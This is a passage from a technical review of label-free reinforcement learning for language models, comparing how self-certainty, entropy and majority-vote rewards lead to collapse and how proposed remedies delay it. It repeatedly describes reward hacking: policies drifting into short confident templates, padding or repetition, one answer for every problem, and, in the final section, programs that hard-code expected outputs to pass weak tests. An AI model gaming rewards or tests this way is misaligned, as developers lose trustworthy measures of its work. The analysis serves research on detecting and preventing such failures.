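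The two runs generated nearly the same number of responses per step, so counting responses instead of steps doesn't explain the difference in timing. Zhao and colleagues' cosine schedule can't fully explain it either. In their two-pass run, the learning rate would still have been about half its maximum at step 58, yet accuracy stayed near its peak. Some other difference in settings or software probably contributed. Until someone finds it, we can apply the figure of about 20 steps only to Zhang and colleagues' setup, not to self-certainty in general.

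### How many updates does a step contain?

The optimiser can use a sampled batch in one weight update or split it into mini-batches and make an update from each. He et al. sampled responses to 64 problems per step. A mini-batch of 64 problems gave one update per step, while a mini-batch of one gave 64 and made majority voting collapse within 20 steps. Mini-batches of 16 and 32 fell in between.

They attribute this to stale responses. The policy generates the whole batch before the first update, so by the 64th update the responses and their rewards come from a policy that is 63 updates out of date. This staleness could well do harm, but the run also made 64 times as many updates per step. The table below lists the staleness and the number of updates for their majority-vote runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, assuming that the most stable combination kept 8 rollouts and one update per step, which did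 better in their tuning.

| Setting | Steps to collapse | Responses | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch of one problem, 8 rollouts | Within 20 | 10,000 | 1,280 |
| 32 rollouts, one update per step | Within 180 | 369,000 | 180 |
| 16 rollouts, one update per step | Within 220 | 225,000 | 220 |
| 8 rollouts, one update per step | None in one pass | 139,000 | About 270 |
| Most stable combination | About 1,000 | 512,000 | About 1,000 |

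The run with a mini-batch of one lasted about as many updates as the most stable run. An update from one problem is noisier than an update from 64, but many optimisers rescale their gradients, so the noisier update can move the weights nearly as far. The simplest explanation is that smaller mini-batches move the policy further per step, whether or not the responses are stale.

Jin and colleagues provide a second test. They made two updates per step by default, then tried six by going over each batch three times. With two updates per step, accuracy peaked between steps 30 and 50 depending on the reward, which is roughly 60 to 100 updates. With six, it peaked at step 20 under all four rewards, which is about 120 updates. If staleness were the main problem, reusing the same responses should have brought the peak after fewer updates, not slightly more.

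The later damage varied more across the rewards. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.2% by step 103, a level the default run reached only at step 200. With negative entropy, accuracy ended at 8.3%, compared with 13.9% in the default run. With probability disparity, it ended at 14.2%, no worse than in the default run, although responses had grown almost to the length limit.

Extra updates move the policy sooner to whatever the reward favours, so they are not harmful in themselves. Going over each batch three times raised the ground-truth run's final accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%, although Jin and colleagues also changed that run's clipping setting.

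Neither group varied the learning rate in these tests, although it directly controls the size of each update. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, cutting the learning rate to a third stopped an early decline in Qwen2.5-7B, which fits the same explanation.

### Rollouts and temperature

Collapse came progressively earlier as the number of rollouts per problem increased, as the table shows. He et al. reason that voting over more rollouts produces stronger, more confident updates toward the majority answer. However, their formula for the exact update doesn't include the number of rollouts, so the effect must come from how the optimiser approximates that update.

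GRPO's arithmetic suggests two ways that larger groups could speed up collapse. Suppose the policy gives its most common answer 95% of the time. In a group of 8, all the responses agree with probability 0.66, and the problem then produces no update. In a group of 32, they all agree with probability only 0.19, so most such problems still produce updates that push the policy toward unanimity. The push is also stronger, because a single dissenting response gets an advantage of −5.57 in a group of 32, compared with −2.65 in a group of 8.

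Measuring the time to collapse in responses instead of training steps changes the comparison. The run with 32 rollouts generated about 369,000 responses before it collapsed, more than the 225,000 in the run with 16. For a developer with a fixed budget for generating text, those two runs don't show that more rollouts are worse. If the 1,000-step run did use 8 rollouts, that setting still looks best, since the run lasted longest in both steps and responses.

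Jin and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. With self-certainty and 16 rollouts, responses had shrunk below 1,000 tokens by step 90. Responses were still 3,000 to 3,200 tokens long when the 8-rollout run ended at step 80 and the 12-rollout run ended at step 70. But the 8-rollout run had generated only 41,000 responses by then, as many as the 16-rollout run had generated by step 40, before the 16-rollout run's accuracy peaked.

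He and colleagues' self-certainty runs, which changed the policy little at any number of rollouts, were almost as insensitive to mini-batch size.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The sampler divides each logit by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34 at a temperature of 0.6, and 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 1.2.

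He and colleagues found that with majority voting, temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 quickly sharpened the policy and destabilised the labels. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered peak accuracy, so they chose 1.0. For rewards based on entropy, log-probability and sequence probability, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse significantly. With self-certainty, the same temperature kept the policy's entropy high throughout and lowered its scores.

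The programming experiments point the other way. Under all four rewards, Jin and colleagues' runs ended with lower accuracy at 1.2 than at 0.8:

| Reward | Final accuracy at 0.8 | Final accuracy at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Negative token entropy | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Probability disparity | 13.4% | 11.8% |

Each gap could be due to chance, but all four go in the same direction, and for three of the rewards the responses at temperature 1.2 ended up especially short, at under 800 tokens. The runs may also have stopped at different steps. Even so, Jin and colleagues' own test gives little reason to recommend high temperatures, as they do in their introduction. Response length may explain the conflict. Their starting model wrote about 7,300 tokens per answer. A flatter distribution has many more chances to derail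 a response that long, and a confidence reward then favours the short ones.

### How much does a KL penalty help?

He and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 to majority voting delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more variable. The penalty changed little for the confidence rewards, though label accuracy was slightly better under the two entropy-style rewards. He and colleagues suggest that the reward and the penalty pull the policy in opposite directions, so training oscillates instead of settling.

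Jin and colleagues call the same coefficient moderately helpful. Their evidence for self-certainty is that a run with the penalty still had 13.0% accuracy at step 80, while the run without it had 9.3% at step 200. Much of that difference could come from the 120 extra steps of training. The other comparisons are mixed. With the penalty, final accuracy was slightly higher for log-probability (14.2% against 13.9%) and probability disparity (14.1% against 13.3%), but lower for negative entropy (12.7% against 13.9%).

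With negative entropy as the reward, the penalty may have delayed the peak in accuracy, which was 16.0% at step 70 with the penalty and 16.6% at step 30 without it. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the penalty again slowed the fall in entropy under all four rewards but did not improve final accuracy much.

A coefficient of 0.005 is small compared with the rewards it has to offset, so these tests don't show that a much larger one would fail. A larger coefficient would also limit the early improvement, and neither group measured the tradeoff between preventing collapse and keeping that improvement.

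### Few problems many times, or many problems once

The clearest experiment on timing varied only the number of distinct training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so each processed 19,200 prompts, counting repeats.

| Problems in the training set | Passes over them | Result |
|---|---|---|
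| 32 | 600 | No collapse |
| 128 | 150 | No collapse |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

The three smallest settings were repeated with three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed, and the 512-problem runs always did. So the boundary lies between 128 and 512 problems for this model, dataset and batch size. There's no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

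A separate comparison of full datasets is less informative. He et al. trained for one pass over each of four collections of math problems, and clear reward hacking appeared only with the two largest, which have about 40,000 and 56,000 problems. One pass over those takes roughly 625 and 875 steps, compared with about 125 and 270 for the smaller two, so the larger datasets may have led to reward hacking only because training lasted longer.

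He and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on a few problems overfits to them locally without changing its general behaviour, whereas training on many problems forces the whole policy to change. To test this, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 for the 32-problem run and about twice that for the 512-problem run.

This is weak support, for two reasons. First, they measured the divergence on the training problems, where local overfitting should produce a large change. A better test would measure it on problems outside the training set. Second, the 32-problem run's figure of 0.057 is probably an average per token, which is hard to compare between runs whose responses differ in length. Their formula covers whole responses, but a policy that goes from giving an answer 40% of the time to always giving it must have a whole-response divergence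 of at least log(1/0.4), or 0.92, on that problem, and the 32-problem run reached near-complete agreement.

A simpler explanation may hold alongside theirs. A majority-vote reward produces no update once all rollouts for a problem give the same answer, and these runs had no KL penalty that could still change the policy. With 32 problems, every step covers the whole set, and the rollouts soon agree on every problem, so most of the 600 steps may have changed almost nothing. With 16,384 problems, nearly every prompt is new, so the rollouts still disagree and updates continue. Counting the problems with non-zero advantages at each step would test this.

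The stability doesn't depend on correct labels. He and colleagues also trained the policy on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong, each with more than 40% of the votes, and it didn't collapse. A policy can apparently learn 32 wrong answers without starting to give one of them to every problem.

These results support test-time training, in which developers train a model on the questions they want answered, without knowing the answers. He et al. trained the same model on all 40 AMC 2023 problems in every step. The majority-vote reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off, and performance on AIME 2024 improved. In a parallel run on DAPO, also with 40 problems per step, performance rose and then fell.

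Confidence rewards should benefit less from small datasets, because they continue to produce updates after the answers agree. Jin and colleagues tested this on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5. Response length collapsed around step 70. Accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10% under self-certainty but stayed near 14% under negative entropy. Under log-probability, the model at step 50 solved about 80% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, but that figure later declined.

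They describe this as slower than collapse on their main training set, but the comparison is uncertain. They report three passes at default settings, which would be about 13 steps of 64 problems each, yet their results run to step 136. Either each step used about six problems, or training went over the set about 31 times. And because the set's 279 problems fall between 128 and 512, the experiment doesn't show whether a confidence reward would also fail on 32 problems.

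### Why fine-tuned models gain less but can last longer

Zhang and colleagues report that an instruction-tuned model gains almost no accuracy over its starting value from intrinsic rewards, while He and colleagues report that fine-tuned models train longest before the policy breaks down. Both findings can hold, because a model can train for a long time without becoming much more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' own results contain both effects:

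| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 before training | 52.4% | 63.6% |
| Best MATH500 checkpoint during training | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Collapse under log-probability | By step 20 | Between steps 60 and 80 |
| Collapse under negative entropy | Between steps 20 and 40 | Between steps 40 and 60 |

The instruction-tuned model took longer to collapse than the base model under both rewards that caused a collapse. But its score never rose above its starting value and declined throughout, so the delay was of little practical use.

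Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mixtures of base and instruction-tuned weights also concerns gains rather than collapse. Mixtures with up to 15% weight on the instruction-tuned model improved substantially, while the one at 20% hardly improved. The change is surprisingly sharp for five percentage points, and without repeated runs, it's hard to tell a real threshold from variation between runs.

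The kind of fine-tuning also affects when collapse comes. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached complete agreement by step 180, as did the base model. Since nearly every problem was new to the policy at that point, complete agreement almost certainly meant that it had stopped answering the question. In the Llama family, every version eventually collapsed. The base model collapsed first, followed by versions with extra mathematical training, a supervised fine-tune, and finally the instruction-tuned model.

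Mathematical pretraining also helped under confidence rewards. Under self-certainty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving when Zhang and colleagues stopped at step 80, with accuracy up from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500 and from 26.5% to 77.9% on GSM8K. Only negative entropy showed a possible decline on MATH500, from 70.0% at step 60 to 67.2%. Eighty steps is less than 1.5 passes over MATH, so these results are evidence of a later peak but don't show that training would stay stable indefinitely.

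Larger models don't reliably last longer before collapsing. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B, and that a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant with extra mathematical training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. They suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to wrong rewards. A learning rate that suits a small model may also be too high for a large one, and testing at a single default rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

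In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a gain from self-certainty lasted until training ended at step 105 in Qwen3-4B, but not in the 1.5B model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the largest of the three, collapsed much as the 1.5B model did. The three models also differ in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about how size affects collapse.

### Using the time to collapse as a measurement

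He and colleagues propose using collapse to judge which base models are worth training on known answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under a majority-vote reward. Wrong answers that differ from the majority are still scored accurately, so reward accuracy can fall this low only when the policy is almost unanimous and almost always wrong. The step therefore marks the very end of a collapse, long after accuracy has peaked.

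The test used a mini-batch of one problem with 8 rollouts to make it faster. Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary training on DAPO with known answers. The collapse step predicted those gains at least as well as the usual alternative, which compares the share of problems a model solves in one attempt with the share it solves at least once in 256.

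Such a test could be useful, since a short diagnostic run takes less compute than full training. The seven runs took 662 steps in total, and He and colleagues estimate that they generated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on known answers. That 5.6-fold reduction assumes 32 problems per step, and it would be 2.8-fold with their default of 64. It also depends on the settings that speed up collapse. A model that took 1,000 steps to collapse at the default batch size would process 64,000 prompts, nearly four times as many as the supervised run it would replace.

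Seven models are too few to establish the predictive claim. Their collapse steps form two groups, with three models at 22 or below and four at 112 or above. If the four late models gain more from reinforcement learning than the three early ones, the correlation will look strong even if the order within each group is random. A random ranking would separate the groups correctly one time in 35. Qwen models also tend to collapse later and respond better to reinforcement learning, so a late collapse might indicate little more than the model's family, which developers already know.

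He and colleagues also say that the measure requires no ground-truth labels. Training requires none, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% does, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the answer key. A sudden jump in agreement might serve as a label-free substitute, though they don't test any such substitute. The 1% threshold can also miss a collapse. If a policy answers 1 to every prompt and more than 1% of the problems have 1 as their answer, its reward accuracy never drops below 1%.

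## Do the proposed remedies stop collapse or delay it?

Most changes to the intrinsic reward have only delayed collapse. The most successful one kept accuracy fairly close to its peak on four models, but for at most 340 steps. By comparison, the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing. Some degenerate output also scores well under each new reward. Checks outside the model avoid part of this problem, but they can be incomplete, and many tasks have none.

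### Voting across paraphrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to make majority voting depend less on how a question is worded. The policy answers a question $x$ and a paraphrase of it, $x'$, and each set of responses holds its own vote. Let $a(y)$ be the final answer in response $y$, and $m(x)$ and $m(x')$ the winners of the two votes. As He and colleagues write it, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1[a(y)=m(x)]+\mathbf 1[a(y)=m(x')]$$

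Suppose most responses to the original question give 12, but most responses to the paraphrase give 15. A vote on the original question alone would reward only 12. With a vote on each version, 12 and 15 each earn one point, so the update favours neither over the other. If 12 wins both votes, it earns two points.

Rewording the questions weakens wrong answers that win only because of the wording, but a misconception that survives rewording still earns full reward. Better labels may slow the drift toward answer collapse, but a policy that answers 1 to every question also still earns full reward.

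### Rewarding agreement and confidence together

Agreement rewards ignore the text before the answer, and self-certainty ignores the answer. Joarder and colleagues therefore combine them. The policy writes seven responses to each prompt. Each response gets an agreement reward, the share of readable answers that match its own, and a self-certainty reward. The method normalises each reward within the group before averaging the two:

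$$A_g=\frac12\cdot\frac{R^{\mathrm{agree}}_g-\mu_{\mathrm{agree}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{agree}}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{R^{\mathrm{cert}}_g-\mu_{\mathrm{cert}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{cert}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The agreement part also includes a small bonus for putting the answer in a box. The order of normalising and adding matters because self-certainty has a much larger scale than agreement. When the researchers added the raw rewards first and normalised the total, self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and peak GSM8K accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 69.4%, compared with 73.0% when they normalised each reward first.

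The formula makes it harder for the model to collapse into a short, confident template whose answer differs from the majority's. Suppose six of seven responses agree and the seventh is such a template. The normalised agreement reward is +0.41 for each of the six and −2.45 for the template. No normalised score in a group of seven can exceed +2.45, so even extreme self-certainty can raise the template's advantage only to zero.

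This protection has two gaps. When all seven responses agree, the agreement term is zero for all of them, so self-certainty alone determines the update. A policy that outputs the same confident template and answer for every prompt also scores very well on both rewards.

The training runs fit this analysis. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to 0.0% between steps 120 and 140 when agreement was the only reward, and it reached zero by step 200 with self-certainty alone. With both rewards, accuracy was still 56.6% at step 240, but it fell to 1.1% by step 260, and the responses became short and template-like. On Qwen2.5-3B, training with both rewards didn't collapse within 340 steps, although MATH500 accuracy fell from a peak of 64.6% to 47.4%.

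### Adding a penalty on a few tokens

To prevent the late collapse, Joarder and colleagues added KL-Cov, adapted from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). It computes a score for each token $y_i$ in the batch:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_i=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

The bars mark averages over the batch. The score is high when a token is already likely and also has a high advantage, so that reinforcing it lowers entropy. The 2% of tokens with the highest scores get a special loss, while the rest keep GRPO's usual clipped one:

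$$-\rho_iA_i+\beta_{\mathrm{cov}}\,|\log\rho_i|$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The second term penalises movement in either direction.

With this addition, none of the four models collapsed. The table gives MATH500 accuracy, with each model's number of training steps in brackets.

| Model | Intuitor, best | Intuitor, final | Combined method, best | Combined method, final | Known answers, final |
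|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (340) | 51.4% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (340) | 61.2% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (240) | 73.0% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (200) | 62.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 64.8% |

Intuitor and the combined method differ greatly in final accuracy, but their best checkpoints are only two to four points apart, so a developer who could stop Intuitor at the right moment would get most of the benefit. On Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the combined method reached its MATH500 peak at step 40, and the remaining steps preserved the gain without adding to it.

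The smallest model may also still be declining slowly under the full method. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.0% at step 60 to 68.3% at step 160 and 64.9% at step 340, while the supervised run finished at 73.2%.

It's unclear why KL-Cov works. Runs with $\beta_{\mathrm{cov}}$ set to 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 stayed stable through step 280. For a token with an advantage of 1, the smallest of these penalties changes the gradient by about 0.05%, which seems far too little to prevent a collapse. But KL-Cov also removes clipping from the tokens it penalizes, and Joarder and colleagues cite research in which clipping lowers entropy under spurious rewards, so removing the clipping may be what helps. A run with the same tokens unclipped and no penalty would test this.

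KL-Cov doesn't prevent collapse without the combined reward. With self-certainty as the only reward, adding KL-Cov raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200. KL-Cov also raised final GSM8K accuracy in supervised training, from 73.3% to 75.7%, so part of its benefit may have little to do with intrinsic rewards.

The researchers ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much collapse times vary between seeds. The paper's title originally described the framework as "collapse-free" but now uses "collapse-resistant", which fits the evidence better.

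### Rewarding responses with small gradients

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, score a response by how strongly training on it would pull on the model's weights. Their method, VIGOR, computes the gradient of the response's average negative log-probability and favours responses for which that gradient is small:

$$S(x,y)=-\sqrt T\,\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\right)\right\rVert_2$$

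The method ranks the eight responses to a prompt by this score, then gives them evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best. Using ranks prevents a few extreme gradients from dominating.

The factor $\sqrt T$ corrects for length. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so their average shrinks in longer responses even if quality stays the same. In Wen and colleagues' measurements, the average norm fell from about 180 at 250 tokens to 90 at 1,000 tokens. Multiplied by $\sqrt T$, it stayed between 2,840 and 2,910.

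Without the correction, Qwen2.5-3B's responses grew long and its GSM8K accuracy ended at 0.08%, compared with 81.80% for the full method. The same model still scored 60.4% on MATH500, so it had not lost all its mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-7B's average across the three mathematics tests fell by only about 1.5 points without the correction.

VIGOR's $\sqrt T$ correction works for ordinary text but not for filler tokens with probability near 1, which contribute almost no gradient. Suppose a 500-token response scores −2,910 and the policy adds 500 such tokens. The sum of the gradients barely changes, so the average halves, while $\sqrt T$ grows by a factor of 1.41. The score improves to about −2,060. VIGOR therefore removes the automatic advantage of length, but it can still reward repetition, much as confidence rewards do.

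During training, VIGOR's responses were shorter than Intuitor's, but their repetition rate was about the same, and higher than under ground-truth rewards. This suggests that VIGOR limits padding without eliminating repeated phrases.

VIGOR's mathematics results are good. After training on MATH with VIGOR, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 59.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 57.1% for Intuitor and 59.2% for training on known answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 69.8%, 66.5% and 67.1%. After training on programming problems instead, the 3B model averaged 23.6% on code tests with VIGOR, below the 25.4% it averaged with Intuitor.

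Wen and colleagues also checked whether better-ranked responses were more often correct. At step 10, the top-ranked responses were correct 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked ones 52.7%. At step 20, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the gap had halved. The researchers attribute this to convergence, but it also means that the ranking had become less informative about correctness. Two early checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether the gap eventually closes.

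Lu and colleagues reran VIGOR as a baseline and got weaker results. In one comparison, its training-batch accuracy fell from 73.2% midway through the run to 65.4% at the end. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even its best checkpoint averaged 21.6% across twelve benchmarks, below the untrained model's 24.7%. They were promoting a competing method, but the Llama result still suggests that VIGOR's success on Qwen2.5 may not transfer to other models.

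### Requiring a win across many tokens

The competing method is Selective Internal Feedback (SIF). It keeps self-certainty as the underlying measure but rewards a response only if it wins a series of comparisons:

1. Exclude responses shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort the tokens in each remaining response from most to least certain. Place ten windows of 100 tokens evenly along the sorted list, and compute the average self-certainty in each.
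3. Compare each pair of responses to the same prompt. One beats the other if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three-quarters of its eligible rivals, and 0 to the others. Skip the prompt if every reward is the same.

These rules stop a few tokens predicted with extreme certainty from determining which response wins. They also prevent training from reinforcing a bare answer or a 100-token template, because both are too short to qualify.

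The proposed remedies don't remove the incentives to pad longer responses or skip steps in them. The method ranks a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten evenly spaced windows of 100 tokens. If a second version of a 1,000-token response adds 90 filler tokens, all more certain than the rest, the last window contains the same tokens but the other nine have higher averages. If it instead deletes the 90 least certain tokens, the first window is unchanged and the other nine have higher averages. Either version wins nine windows, one more than the method requires.

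Lu and colleagues trained three models for 115 steps on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on their twelve benchmarks. The SIF column uses final checkpoints, while the Intuitor and supervised columns use the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
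| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The researchers used labels to choose the Intuitor checkpoint, which made it harder to beat, but SIF still beat it on all three models. SIF also beat training on known answers on two of them, which is a reason to suspect that the supervised baseline could have been better tuned.

The voting rules appear to help beyond the effect of discarding responses. Excluding responses under 550 tokens while keeping Intuitor's reward gave a final accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for Intuitor without the filter and 72.7% for SIF. Random filtering at SIF's rate gave 61.8%. In a separate test, a simple binary reward did not prevent collapse. Giving the two most certain responses in each group a reward of 1 and the rest 0 raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but final accuracy was 6.1%.

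SIF didn't completely prevent decline. Its training-batch accuracy fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. Longer runs would be needed to tell whether SIF's accuracy would level off or eventually collapse too.

### How long are these tests?

The table gives the length of each test in both steps and responses.

| Method | Longest run | Responses | Outcome |
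|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and self-certainty | 340 steps | 300,000 | The 1.5B model collapsed by step 260 |
| The same with KL-Cov | 340 steps | 300,000 | No collapse, some decline at 1.5B |
| VIGOR | 198 steps | About 177,000 | No late decline in its developers' run |
| SIF | 115 steps | 59,000 | Small decline |

The VIGOR figure is based on the assumption that the 198-step run used the batch size listed for the 7B model. At that size, 66 steps make one pass over MATH, so 198 steps would make three.

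All four runs ended before the roughly 512,000 responses at which He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run collapsed. A remedy that only doubled the time to collapse could therefore look like a complete solution in some of these tests. How fast accuracy declines late in training is more informative than whether it has reached zero. However, Joarder and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as did Wen and colleagues, and this can hide such a decline.

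### Which measurements give a warning?

Early stopping needs no new reward. The difficulty is choosing when to stop without labels.

When self-certainty is the reward, entropy can fall well before accuracy collapses. In the 1.5B run by Joarder and colleagues, token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 72.9% at step 40, was still 64.8% at step 80, and didn't reach zero until step 200. A developer watching entropy could have stopped training more than 100 steps before accuracy reached zero. Entropy is less useful for finding the peak, because it also falls while accuracy is improving.

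Agreement rewards give less warning of collapse. When the same researchers trained on agreement alone, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between two checkpoints 20 steps apart, and entropy and response length rose only after the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw the majority-vote reward jump at about the time accuracy collapsed, so vote agreement may help confirm a collapse but not predict one.

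Developers can save checkpoints and return to an earlier one once they notice the damage, but going back a single checkpoint may not be enough. In the agreement run, the step-120 model still did well on GSM8K, but its MATH500 accuracy had already fallen to 35.4% from a peak of 55.6%.

The level of the confidence reward doesn't reliably signal collapse either. In Lu and colleagues' Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. The same level can mean something quite different for another model. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the responses had already collapsed while self-certainty was still below 37.

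Lu and colleagues also tested signals as filters. They kept Intuitor's reward but excluded responses on the wrong side of each threshold. They based the thresholds on a preliminary run in which they watched accuracy fall.

| Filter | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Self-certainty at most 56 | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Variance of self-certainty at most 58 | 68.1% | 65.6% |
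| At least 550 tokens | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Entropy at least 0.08 | 66.7% | 61.4% |

Filtering on length and variance helped most, but only by about three points. Filtering on entropy made the result slightly worse, and after the first few steps accuracy was 28.8%, compared with 45.3% without a filter. Entropy can help detect problems in a whole run but may be a poor way to select individual responses, because low entropy on an easy problem can reflect justified confidence.

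Researchers have tested repetition less systematically as a warning sign. Between Intuitor's best and final checkpoints, the most frequent word's share of a response rose from 9.1% to 11.5%, which would be easy to miss. One response from the final checkpoint repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had earlier computed 284 divided by 2. Its self-certainty was higher than at the best checkpoint. A repetition counter might flag such a response, but it couldn't tell whether the checking was useful.

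Stopping training after a fixed number of steps is cruder and might work just as well. In the four Intuitor runs by Joarder and colleagues, accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH500 peaked between steps 20 and 60. Those runs used one recipe, with 882 responses per step, and other settings would need their own limit. A developer could find one using a small labelled validation set, which takes much less work than labelling all the training data, but the method would no longer be label-free.

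### Intrinsic training before ground-truth training

Another option is to train briefly on an intrinsic reward, then switch to rewards based on known answers or tests before the policy degenerates. Zhao and colleagues report a MATH500 accuracy of 0.672 for Intuitor followed by GRPO on known answers, compared with 0.644 for two epochs of GRPO alone. The gap is 14 of the 500 problems, and its standard error would be about 15 problems if the two scores were independent, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

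Jin and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on code. They trained each checkpoint from intrinsic training for 40 more steps with test cases as the reward. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench.

| Intrinsic reward | GRPO from step 50 | GRPO from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Negative token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |

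The paper concludes that starting GRPO from early checkpoints matches training from scratch, while later checkpoints are too damaged for GRPO to recover. The results support the claim about later checkpoints well only for self-certainty. For the other two rewards in the table, the gaps are less than half a percentage point, and accuracy was still rising in both runs that started from step 105.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to low entropy, which leaves too little variation among the rollouts for GRPO to learn from. Low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because policies with almost the same entropy recovered to different degrees. At step 105, trajectory entropy was about 0.14 under self-certainty and 0.13 under the other two rewards. Self-certainty pushes down the probability of nearly every token in the vocabulary, which might make lost behaviour harder to recover, though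 the experiment doesn't test this.

The two studies also test different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a stage of intrinsic training is better than a second epoch with labels, while the code experiment tested whether it can replace some training on test cases. With a switch at step 50, the policy needed only 40 steps of test execution, whereas GRPO from scratch reached 15.4% at step 100. That could be a useful saving, but the right control is GRPO from scratch at step 40, because the intrinsic stage saved nothing if that run had already reached about 15%.

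The starting models may explain the rest of the disagreement. Intuitor's early formatting gains could make a base model a better starting point for supervised training. The model in the code experiment was already fine-tuned for reasoning, so its formatting had less room to improve.

### Checks outside the model

He et al. argue that it is more promising to take the reward from something the policy can't change. Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A computer can test a proposed antiderivative by evaluating it at a few points, run a program on test inputs, or check a formal proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. They write that "a Lean proof checker does not hallucinate" and that a compiler works equally well whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program.

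This removes the weakness of intrinsic rewards. A policy can't make a wrong proof valid by becoming more confident in it, and answering 1 to every problem fails whenever the answer isn't 1. Unlabelled text offers a related check. Reinforcement Pre-Training, for example, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of existing text. The policy doesn't choose that text, so it can't make the task easier by writing something repetitive.

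A test suite stays the same during training, but the reward can still become less accurate because the policy may learn to write wrong programs that pass. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct and 2% of the wrong ones pass a weak set of tests, so about 93% of the rewarded programs are correct. If the policy later learns to hard-code the expected outputs in another 20% of its programs, only about half of the rewarded programs are correct.

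This resembles what happened when Zhao and colleagues froze their self-certainty scorer and the policy came to produce a kind of text that the scorer overrated. A fixed scorer is safe only if its errors are hard to find or don't matter. Good tests are much harder to fool than a confidence score, but writing them takes work. The dataset Jin and colleagues used adds extensive test cases to its programming problems so that fewer wrong programs pass. They note that comprehensive test suites are rarely available for real software projects, where a change can involve many files and running the code requires an isolated environment.

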